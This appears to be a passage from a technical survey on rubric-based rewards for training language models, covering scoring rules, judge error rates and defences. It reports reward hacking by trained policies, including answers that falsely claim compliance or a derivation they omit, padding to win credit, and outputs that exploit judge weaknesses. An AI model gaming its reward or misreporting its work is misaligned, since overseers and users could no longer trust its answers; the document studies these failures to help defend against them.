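These figures can't show whether Rubrics on Trial is better than RubricArmor, because the main results use different models to write the rubrics. Even when the models are the same, the baseline results differ. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing rubrics directly and GPT-4.1-mini applying them, *Rubric Armor* reports 83.5 percent on JudgeBench as a whole, while *Rubrics on Trial* reports no more than 75.6 percent on any of the benchmark's four parts. Differences in the prompt or settings may therefore matter as much as the choice of method. The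 papers also share a lead author and several co-authors, so they don't provide independent support for each other.

Both papers trained three small Qwen models on the resulting rubrics, and both methods came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, RubricArmor raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.9 to 33.6 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for directly written rubrics. It raised the average on HealthBench-Hard from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6. These results are encouraging because they come from outside the training rubrics, but the RubricArmor runs lasted only about 47 updates (2,000 prompts, three passes and batches of 128). In several of the longer runs described earlier, the reference judge's score was still rising at that point and peaked at steps 200 to 250.

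### Whether training will find the loophole

An audit can show that a bad answer would score well, but not that the policy will learn to write it. For example, if none of the answers sampled for a prompt recommends a needless test, training on those answers does not reinforce the habit, even if the rubric would not penalize it.

An audit can also miss flaws that training would exploit, and this is the more serious problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training sampled about a million answers, 80 for each prompt, and every update changed which answers the policy produced next. Seven rounds of attack on a rubric can't match that search, so a clean audit doesn't show that the rubric is safe.

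The edit test also has a mixed record of predicting the effects of training. It found the largest rewards for added material in medicine, where training did the most damage. But adding correct material raised the reward more in writing than in science, even though training improved the writing model's answers on the general criteria and made the science model's worse. The rewards for naming an item would not have predicted the loss in science either.

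Before training, the developer can sample a group of answers to each prompt to get some idea of the immediate risk. If a habit already appears in some of the answers, and those answers score higher than the rest of their group, the first updates will probably reinforce it. A habit that doesn't appear may still emerge later in training. The check is more conclusive for best-of-n selection, because the model doesn't change and the developer can read the winning answers before using them.

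## Writing criteria and adding them up

When an audit finds that a rubric favours the wrong answers, the developer can change the criteria or the rule that turns verdicts into a score. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute narrowing to rubrics that omit important failures, such as padding and false claims. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to combining the verdicts in a weighted sum.

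### Why training favours the easy criteria

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the total weight of the rubric. Under additive aggregation, the expected score and the value of improving on one criterion are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{W}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

The second expression contains only weights. Suppose a referral to hospital and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight. To make the referral, the policy has to recognise an emergency from a short description, whereas it can add the reminder to almost any answer. Training can therefore raise the score faster by adding reminders. The reminder also earns full credit when the referral is missing, so easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. The reward favours such answers, but this doesn't prove that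 training will produce them.

Conjunctive grouping gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. The group's weight $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of its criteria's weights. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k \frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \prod_{i \in k} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

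Now the value of improving on one criterion depends on how often the policy meets the other criteria in its group. For a group of three equally weighted criteria, the table gives the value of improving on each as a share of the group's weight.

| Criterion | How often the policy meets it | Value under addition | Value under grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
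| Hard | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Within a group, the value of each criterion is inversely proportional to the probability that the policy meets it. The policy meets the hard criterion a third as often as an easy one, so improving on the hard one is worth three times as much.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion works less well when several criteria are hard. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, each hard criterion would be worth 0.27, less than under addition. Successes would also be rarer. In the table's example, an answer meets all three criteria 24 percent of the time, so a sample of eight answers has an 89 percent chance of including at least one success. With two hard criteria, that chance drops to 49 percent. If no sampled answer succeeds, the group's advantages are all zero.

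### Regrouping the headache rubric

Suppose a developer puts the headache rubric's criteria for referral, hydration and disclaimers in one group, worth 9 points, and its criteria for causes and headings in another, worth 4.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: only the referral | 5/13 | 0/13 |
| B: everything except the referral | 8/13 | 4/13 |
| B with a referral added | 13/13 | 13/13 |

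Adding a referral to B is now worth 9 points instead of 5, so a policy that writes answers like B has a stronger incentive to add one. But Answer A, which would get the person to hospital, scores no better than a blank answer, and its score won't change unless it includes both hydration advice and a disclaimer. B still beats A, now by 4 points instead of 3.

No other grouping of these five criteria would put A ahead. If the referral has its own group, the scores stay at 5 and 8. If it shares a group with anything else, A gets nothing and B gets the points for any remaining groups. Grouping can encourage the policy to complete a partly good answer, but it can't make a short, correct answer beat a long one that leaves out the main point.

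A safer rule is to group only criteria that every acceptable answer must meet. In the example, a reply can be right without mentioning hydration, so omitting it shouldn't cancel the credit for the referral.

### How ProRubric builds its groups

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, has a language model do the grouping once for each prompt, before training starts.

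1. The model reads the prompt and its checklist, usually 20 to 30 criteria, and divides the criteria into two to five groups called dimensions. In medicine, these follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. Its instructions forbid lists of terms to mention and tell it to resolve any contradictions between criteria.
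3. It adds a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole dimension however good the rest of the answer is. Delaying urgent care is one example.
4. A program gives each dimension the total of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. It also checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one dimension, but not that the new text is medically correct.
5. During training, the judge reads the paragraphs and gives one yes-or-no verdict per dimension. The program takes the weighted sum of these verdicts, and GRPO runs as usual.

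For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Some of the things that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | No advice to get urgent care, or no advice about not eating or drinking |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 | Only harmless causes, or a definite diagnosis |
| Describing the expected tests | 36 | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
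| Communicating clearly | 20 | Unexplained jargon, or no closing summary of the safety message |

An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. Explaining causes is worth twice as many points as recognising the emergency, because the method adds up the weights in the original checklist, which put more weight on causes. A developer who uses ProRubric should review both the dimensions' weights and the failure clauses. Under the first failure clause, an answer that sends the patient to hospital but doesn't mention eating or drinking gets no credit for recognising the emergency.

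Failure clauses do penalize some bad additions. When the researchers added a recommendation for a needless, risky test to the untrained model's answers, the ProRubric score fell by 5.8 points, while the weighted-sum score barely changed. Deleting the key advice lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of those answers had already failed the relevant dimension.

### Which parts of ProRubric matter

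The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several variants of the medical reward, using three random seeds for each. Two variants kept the original criteria word for word. One grouped them as ProRubric does. In the other, the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark out of ten.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Full HealthBench rubrics | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
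| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one mark for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with marks from 0 to 3 | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost on the physicians' criteria. Since the wording was the same, this is good evidence that the scoring rule contributed to the loss. Scores on the full HealthBench rubrics also rose, so the improvement didn't reduce how much the model covered.

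The results give much less support to the rest of the method. Giving a single mark for the original, unrewritten list worked as well as ProRubric, with less variation in scores across seeds. Partial credit did about as well as yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is best. Removing the failure clauses lowered scores by 2.3 points on average, but this may understate their effect because the researchers removed only sentences with explicit failure wording.

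DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the dimensions and also judged the results, which could have favoured ProRubric. When GPT-5.6-luna judged the same models, the weighted sum scored 14.4, grouping the original criteria 22.4, the single mark 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3. All three alternatives still beat the sum, but ProRubric scored lowest of the three. For the larger Qwen3-8B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the single mark scored 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the sum 29.5.

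Rewriting seems to help more in science. ProRubric beat the weighted sum there by an average of 7.5 points on the four general criteria, while the variants that kept the original wording gained at most 3.2. Many science criteria require a particular derivation, and the researchers suggest that a long list of them overloads the judge. Rewriting each science criterion without grouping gained only about 2 points, so the benefit seems to depend on both rewriting and grouping.

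### Where ProRubric falls short

ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still 17 points below the untrained model. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in 67 percent of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 percent.

The researchers' explanation is that ProRubric still adds scores across dimensions, so extra material can still earn points. That can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with one dimension has no scores to add together, yet it scored no better. About two-thirds of its sampled groups had identical rewards, which weakened the training signal, but a weaker signal alone should have left the model closer to its starting point. Under every variant in the table, the answers stayed more than three times as long as the untrained model's. It seems more likely that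 the dimensions themselves require too much, since they come from the same checklists.

A KL penalty narrows the gap. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on the full rubrics, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. The weighted sum needed a coefficient of 0.04 to do about as well on the physicians' criteria, and at that setting its score on the full rubrics had fallen to 28.4. For a developer who wants high scores on both, ProRubric with a mild penalty is the better choice.

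ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, with 61.1 against 62.9 for the smaller model and 64.9 against 65.8 for the larger. ResearchQA questions often require a full survey of methods, and ProRubric's answers sometimes left out the less common ones. Rewarding each item separately is reasonable when the reader wants a complete list.

### Gates and links between criteria

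The score can only put Answer A ahead of B if it treats the referral differently from the other criteria. One way to do this is with a gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train models that answer questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The whole answer gets zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise, it gets the usual weighted sum.

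Links are less drastic. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, start from the observation that some criteria make sense only when others hold. Credit for using evidence, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong. A penalty for omitting a note of medical uncertainty should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such links in each rubric before training. The program then discounts each criterion's score $s_i$ according to its prerequisites:

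$$\hat q_i = s_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\hat q_j$ is the discounted score of criterion $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of $i$'s credit that remains when prerequisite $j$ fails completely. The researchers set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when $i$ wouldn't apply at all without $j$. The final reward is the weighted sum of the discounted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

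Suppose the referral is an essential criterion, or a prerequisite for the other four criteria in the headache rubric. The scores become:

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 38% | 62% |
| Two groups | 0% | 31% |
| Gate on the referral | 38% | 0% |
| Strong link to the referral | 38% | 12% |
| Weak link to the referral | 38% | 37% |

The gate gives the clearest result, but a mistaken verdict on the referral would reduce the whole score to zero. Grouping has a similar weakness. If a judge recognises each met criterion 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, an answer that meets all four criteria in a group gets credit for the group only 66 percent of the time.

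Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with the weighted sum and with a hard version of the same links, which gives a criterion no credit when its prerequisite fails. They trained two models with three seeds each. The table shows average scores on benchmarks of medical conversation, writing and legal reasoning.

| Scoring rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
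| Hard links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard links did worse than no links, which suggests that strict rules are risky when the judge is unreliable. The training judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B. On 300 human-labelled cases, hard links kept only 23 percent of the credit that criteria deserved when their prerequisites were met, compared with 65 percent for GEAR. ProRubric's groups may have avoided this problem because the judge decides on a whole dimension at once instead of having to get a chain of separate verdicts right.

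The links have to be the right ones, since rewiring them at random lowered the first model's score on the medical benchmark to 55.8, below the weighted sum's 56.7 and GEAR's 62.9. Writing the conditions into the criteria and then using an ordinary sum takes very little work and gives over half of GEAR's benefit. This scored 70.2 across both models and all three benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR. For example, in the headache rubric, "gives advice on hydration" would become "gives advice on hydration and also refers the person to urgent care".

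These gains don't show that links prevent narrowing, because all three benchmarks use rubrics. People preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73 percent of decided comparisons, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric and weren't experts checking facts. The researchers point out that links can't supply criteria that the rubric omits.

### Adding negative criteria

If a rubric lacks a penalty, a developer can try adding one. Ryu and colleagues trained one model on rubrics with two extra criteria, which required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. For another model, they kept the original rubrics but gave more weight to absence criteria. They compared both models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this training on medical prompts, using GPT-5.4 as the judge.

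| Reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Absence criteria met | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 40.4% | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 37.2% | 9,195 |
| With two general criteria | 4.3% | 34.0% | 8,457 |
| With more weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | not reported | 9,106 |

Neither change did much. The model trained with the two extra criteria met fewer absence criteria than the one trained on the ordinary sum. The extra criteria may have had too little weight. If each had average weight in a rubric of 30, the two together would make up about 6 percent of the total, and the policy could offset failing both by meeting two more presence criteria. The extra criteria are also very strict. If every sampled answer contains at least one needless sentence, every answer fails the first criterion, so that criterion has no effect on the update.

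*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave much more weight to its extra criterion, which asks for a relevant answer that suits the person. In a rubric with four dimensions, this criterion would carry a fifth of the new total. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum raised the score on the physicians' criteria by 8.2 points. The experiments differ in other ways, but this is some evidence that a general penalty needs substantial weight.

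A negative criterion is even stronger if failing it cancels the whole reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other odd artifacts, and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but they give only examples as evidence, with no before-and-after rates.

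They also compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of criteria met.

| Reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

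The last average is calculated from the three columns, whereas He and colleagues report 55.7. They describe the mixed reward as a middle option, but it did worst of the three on their category scores. The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, though it trailed by 8 points on instructions from earlier in the conversation. The test counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which gives an advantage to a model trained on the same rule. That rule suits explicit instructions, because someone who asks for five items in a table wants both the five items and the table. It suits medical advice less well, because a rubric of 30 criteria usually includes several that a good answer could skip.

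General criteria also can't replace specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using the same list of criteria for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each prompt.

### Rewarding precision

A judge can also check each sentence of an answer, so nobody has to list the possible errors in advance. Ryu and colleagues treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of wanted content that the answer includes. They add a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both needed and true. Their method, FORK, calculates precision in four steps.

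1. A language model splits the answer into $n$ units of about a sentence each and discards headings, greetings and transitions.
2. It matches each criterion to the sentences that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit to divide equally among its sentences, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each.
3. It sets a threshold for the answer. A sentence whose total credit reaches the threshold counts as needed ($N_i = 1$).
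4. Separately, it checks whether everything the sentence claims is true ($C_i = 1$).

Precision $P$ and recall $R$ then combine in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with precision and recall of 0.6 scores 0.6. If added material raised recall to 0.8 but cut precision to 0.3, the score would fall to 0.44, while a plain average would fall only to 0.55.

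In the headache example, suppose Answer A is one true, needed sentence. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 5/13, so it scores 0.56. Answer B has a recall of 8/13 and beats A only if more than about half its sentences are needed and true.

On the same medical prompts as above, FORK with $\beta = 1$ produced these results:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
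|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three-quarters of the weighted sum's gain in recall, with answers less than half as long. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall was 35.8 and precision 49.0, and the share of absence criteria met rose to 42.9 percent. Rewarding answers for being preferred overall to the untrained model's did nearly as well in the rubric-free comparison but covered less of the rubric. The judge's instructions in that comparison favour short, accurate answers, so the win rates probably overstate the difference that readers would notice.

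The harmonic mean matters because a plain average lets a gain in one measure make up for a loss in the other, much as easy criteria make up for harder ones in a weighted sum. With a plain average of precision and recall, precision rose to 55.3 while recall fell to 26.2.

FORK could worsen narrowing because it counts a sentence as needed only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the headache rubric had no criterion for urgent care, the sentence telling the person to go to hospital would lower the answer's precision. An ordinary rubric would ignore it. FORK therefore needs a more complete rubric than the weighted sum, though it needs fewer penalties. Its training judge was also less reliable about which sentences were needed than about which were true. The judge's correlation with a panel of stronger models was 0.53 for need and 0.70 for truth.

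### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether the weighted sum or the lack of penalties causes the damage. It tried replacing the sum and adding a penalty on its medical model, separately and together. A change that removes a cause should help even when made alone. The table gives scores on the physicians' criteria, where the untrained model scored 54.1.

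| Scoring rule | Original rubric | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Each change helps whether or not the other is in place. The extra criterion adds 6 to 8 points, and replacing the sum adds 9 to 11. Together they recover up to 18 of the 28 points lost, so the two explanations are compatible and neither accounts for the whole loss.

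The experiment probably overstates both effects. The extra criterion overlaps with the physicians' criteria, so part of its gain comes from training on something close to the test. A judge giving one mark for the whole list can also take off points for padding or errors that no criterion mentions, so this scoring method may itself supply some of the missing penalties. Grouping the original criteria avoids most of that problem. With one seed per subject, it recovered all 7 points lost in dialogue but only 2.6 of the 11.2 lost in science.

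FORK's results seem to point to missing penalties as the problem, because its recall is still a weighted sum, yet its answers beat the untrained model's. But FORK also changes how the penalty enters the score, and Ryu and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding similar penalties as ordinary criteria. A penalty has little effect if the policy can easily make up for it on other criteria. The evidence therefore favours adding the missing penalties in a form that other criteria can't easily offset, such as a failure clause, a gate or a precision term.

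No experiment has tested FORK on the physicians' criteria or combined it with grouping, so the best combination is unknown. Asking the judge for one mark on the whole list is the easiest change to try, since it needs no new criteria, groups or links, but the developer can no longer see which criteria earned the reward. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, though they note that explicit weights are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

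## Choosing and checking the judge

Every scoring rule depends on the judge's verdicts, and a judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and a false negative denies credit for a criterion that the answer does meet. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests the checking programs used in reinforcement learning, links false positives more directly than false negatives to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. Once the model produces an answer that earns undeserved credit, training makes similar answers more likely, so the model can exploit the judge's errors without any information about how the judge works.

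### Why undeserved credit does more harm

Random errors do the least damage. Suppose a judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, whatever the answers look like. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ is the judge's, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

Gupta and Joshi explain that GRPO removes the first term when it subtracts the group's mean. The true signal remains, multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If both error rates are 20 percent, the signal shrinks to 60 percent, which mostly slows learning. The formula treats false positives and false negatives alike, but in an experiment on writing code, false positives did more harm. With $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 without errors.

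Errors tied to a feature of the answer are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in an automatic checker. When the word "python" led the checker to accept wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. In another experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector. Training took longer, but both models still had to solve the problem to earn the reward.

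False negatives can do more harm in a rubric than this experiment suggests. If a judge recognises a referral only when the answer says "emergency department", the policy just learns to use that phrase. But if the judge never recognises a referral, every answer gets the same verdict on that criterion, so it has no effect on the advantage, as if the developer had deleted it.

### Error rates of candidate judges

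Mahmoud and colleagues gave seven candidate judges the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of their reference panel.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
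| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

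Every candidate made more false positives than false negatives. The three figures for each subject add up to about 100, so the error columns are shares of all criteria, which makes the errors look rarer than they are. On the researchers' medical test prompts, the untrained model met about 29 percent of the criteria by weight. If the same share was met here, about 32 percent of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave in medicine were undeserved, compared with about 16 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

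Agreement with the panel is a poor basis for choosing a judge on its own. Under the same assumption, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the panel on about 71 percent of medical criteria, a higher rate than Qwen3-30B-A3B's, but the policy would learn nothing from it. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but made about 50 percent more false positives, so GPT-OSS-20B looks like the safer training judge.

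These rates also come from answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A developer should therefore test each candidate judge on blank answers, single symbols and stock openings, and repeat the error count on the policy's own answers once training has started.

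### What a better judge costs

Many developers still use weak judges, partly to save money. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. Their medical run needed about a million judge calls, so the extra cost per call adds up. But training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the HealthBench score by 10.2 points, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-OSS-20B might offer a better balance of size and accuracy. It has about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, yet its false-positive rate was only 0.2 points higher in each subject. The researchers didn't train a policy with it, so a developer would need to test it in a short training run.

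How the judge works through the rubric also affects the cost. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, found that judges did better when they graded one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist, and better still when they reasoned explicitly. With a rubric of 30 criteria, a separate call for each one would turn a million calls into 30 million. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, separate calls changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. If the difference is that small, a stronger judge is probably a better use of the money, although separate calls may help more on hard criteria.

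A second judge could also recheck some of the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a system for mathematics, TinyV, that consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer. Rubric judges mostly err by accepting too much, so a second judge would instead recheck the criteria the first one marked as met. The second judge must not share the first one's mistakes. A different design doesn't guarantee that, as the title of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges: Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places* (2026) indicates.

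### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 overclaims from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types. The examples below are invented and use the headache question.

| Error | Criterion | What the answer contains | Share of cases |
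|---|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | "Refers the person to urgent care and tells them not to drive" | Only the referral | 36.0% |
| Treats what is implied as stated | "States that a sudden headache can mean bleeding in the brain" | "Sudden headaches can be serious" | 34.6% |
| Accepts the right topic for the right claim | "Warns against taking aspirin before a scan" | "Aspirin can relieve a headache" | 29.4% |

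The judge's most common specific mistake, at 32.9 percent of cases, was to accept a criterion with two or more requirements when only part of it was met. Mahmoud and colleagues had told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, but that instruction alone didn't prevent the mistake.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training, between subjects or between judges, even though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many overclaims as GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric judging, but that conclusion depends partly on how they classified the errors. GPT-5.4 belonged to the panel that had rejected the criteria, and a smaller model from the same family sorted its explanations into the three types. If those models tend to describe errors in the same few ways, the mix would look more stable than it is. People could check this by classifying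 a few hundred cases.

### Split compound criteria

In the first check, before training, the developer looks for criteria that contain "and", "with" or "because" and splits those that join separate requirements. For example, "Refers the person to urgent care and tells them not to drive" becomes two criteria. The developer has to divide the original weight between them so that together they don't count for more than the original.

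Splitting also changes the reward by letting an answer earn partial credit. If one half is useless without the other, the developer can use conjunctive grouping to give credit only when both are met. Splitting could remove at most one-third of overclaims, those that come from a missing part, because the judge can still accept the wrong claim or infer an unstated one when it checks each half. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test splitting in any of their runs.

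### Require a quotation for every credit

If the judge has to quote the words that satisfy a criterion, it should find nothing to quote when the answer only implies the point. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) number the lines of each answer and ask the judge for exact quotations with line numbers. A script then checks whether each quotation appears on the line the judge gave. When they analyzed training answers, they also removed credit if the quoted text was only a heading or asked for an answer without giving one.

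A judge can misread a passage that it quotes correctly. In the aspirin example, it could quote a real sentence about aspirin and still miss that the sentence gives the opposite advice. Some criteria have no single passage to quote, so Wang and colleagues let the judge mark these as properties of the whole answer. For a criterion such as "contains no false claims", a developer could instead ask the judge to list the claims it checked.

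### Let a program do the counting

Language models are unreliable at counting words or letters by reading. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small judge, ReVeR, that can write and run a short Python program when a criterion concerns something countable. In one test, a user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR chose the answer with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a larger judge that compares two answers by reading them, had the same criterion but chose the answer with 13 every time.

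On instructions that a program can check, ReVeR picked the better of two answers in up to 83.3 percent of cases, compared with 70.8 percent for Rubric-ARM. The model that ReVeR started from scored just 70.7 percent with the same tool for running programs, so the gain also depended on training the judge to use it. The stronger model that supplied ReVeR's training examples wrote programs that failed 29 percent of the time. For fixed requirements such as a word limit, a developer can avoid this problem by writing the check once instead of having a language model write it.

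Few medical or scientific criteria involve counting, so this check matters most for format and explicit instructions. Programs also check only the literal requirement, so a policy could pass the letter test by adding a row of p's to the end of its answer.

### Regrade answers that claim success

A policy can also learn to tell the judge that it has met the criteria. He et al. saw this in the work on complicated instructions described earlier, and the two newer papers measure how severe this behavior can become.

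Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against several judges and examined its answers to the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The accuracy column gives the share of prompts on which the answer followed every instruction.

| Training judge | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | Accuracy |
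|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10 | 1 | 72.1% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% |
| ReVeR, two versions | 15 and 23 | 2 and 2 | 76.0% |

The claims of compliance seem to have caused some of the failures to follow instructions. IFEval has a looser score that also tests each answer without its first or last line and without bold or italic marks. On that score, the Rubric-ARM policy reached 75.4 percent, slightly above the untrained model's 74.5 percent. Many of its answers would therefore have followed the instructions without the added text.

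Liu and Wang point out that a claim of compliance can't change the count a program returns. But Rubric-RM also judges by reading alone, and its policy hardly ever made such claims, so a judge without tools doesn't always produce this behaviour. Liu and Wang trained each policy once, so chance may also have played a part.

Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in science. They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had been given the rubric, then trained it against the rubric with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In one answer, the model didn't derive the formula the user had asked for. It wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the answer met the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from another policy that did supply formulas.

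After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the model's answers for such claims. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims of success alone and to quote supporting text. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Most of that drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the average to 0.422 before the script checked the quotations. So the judge could recognise most of the empty claims when given suitable instructions, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of having to quote.

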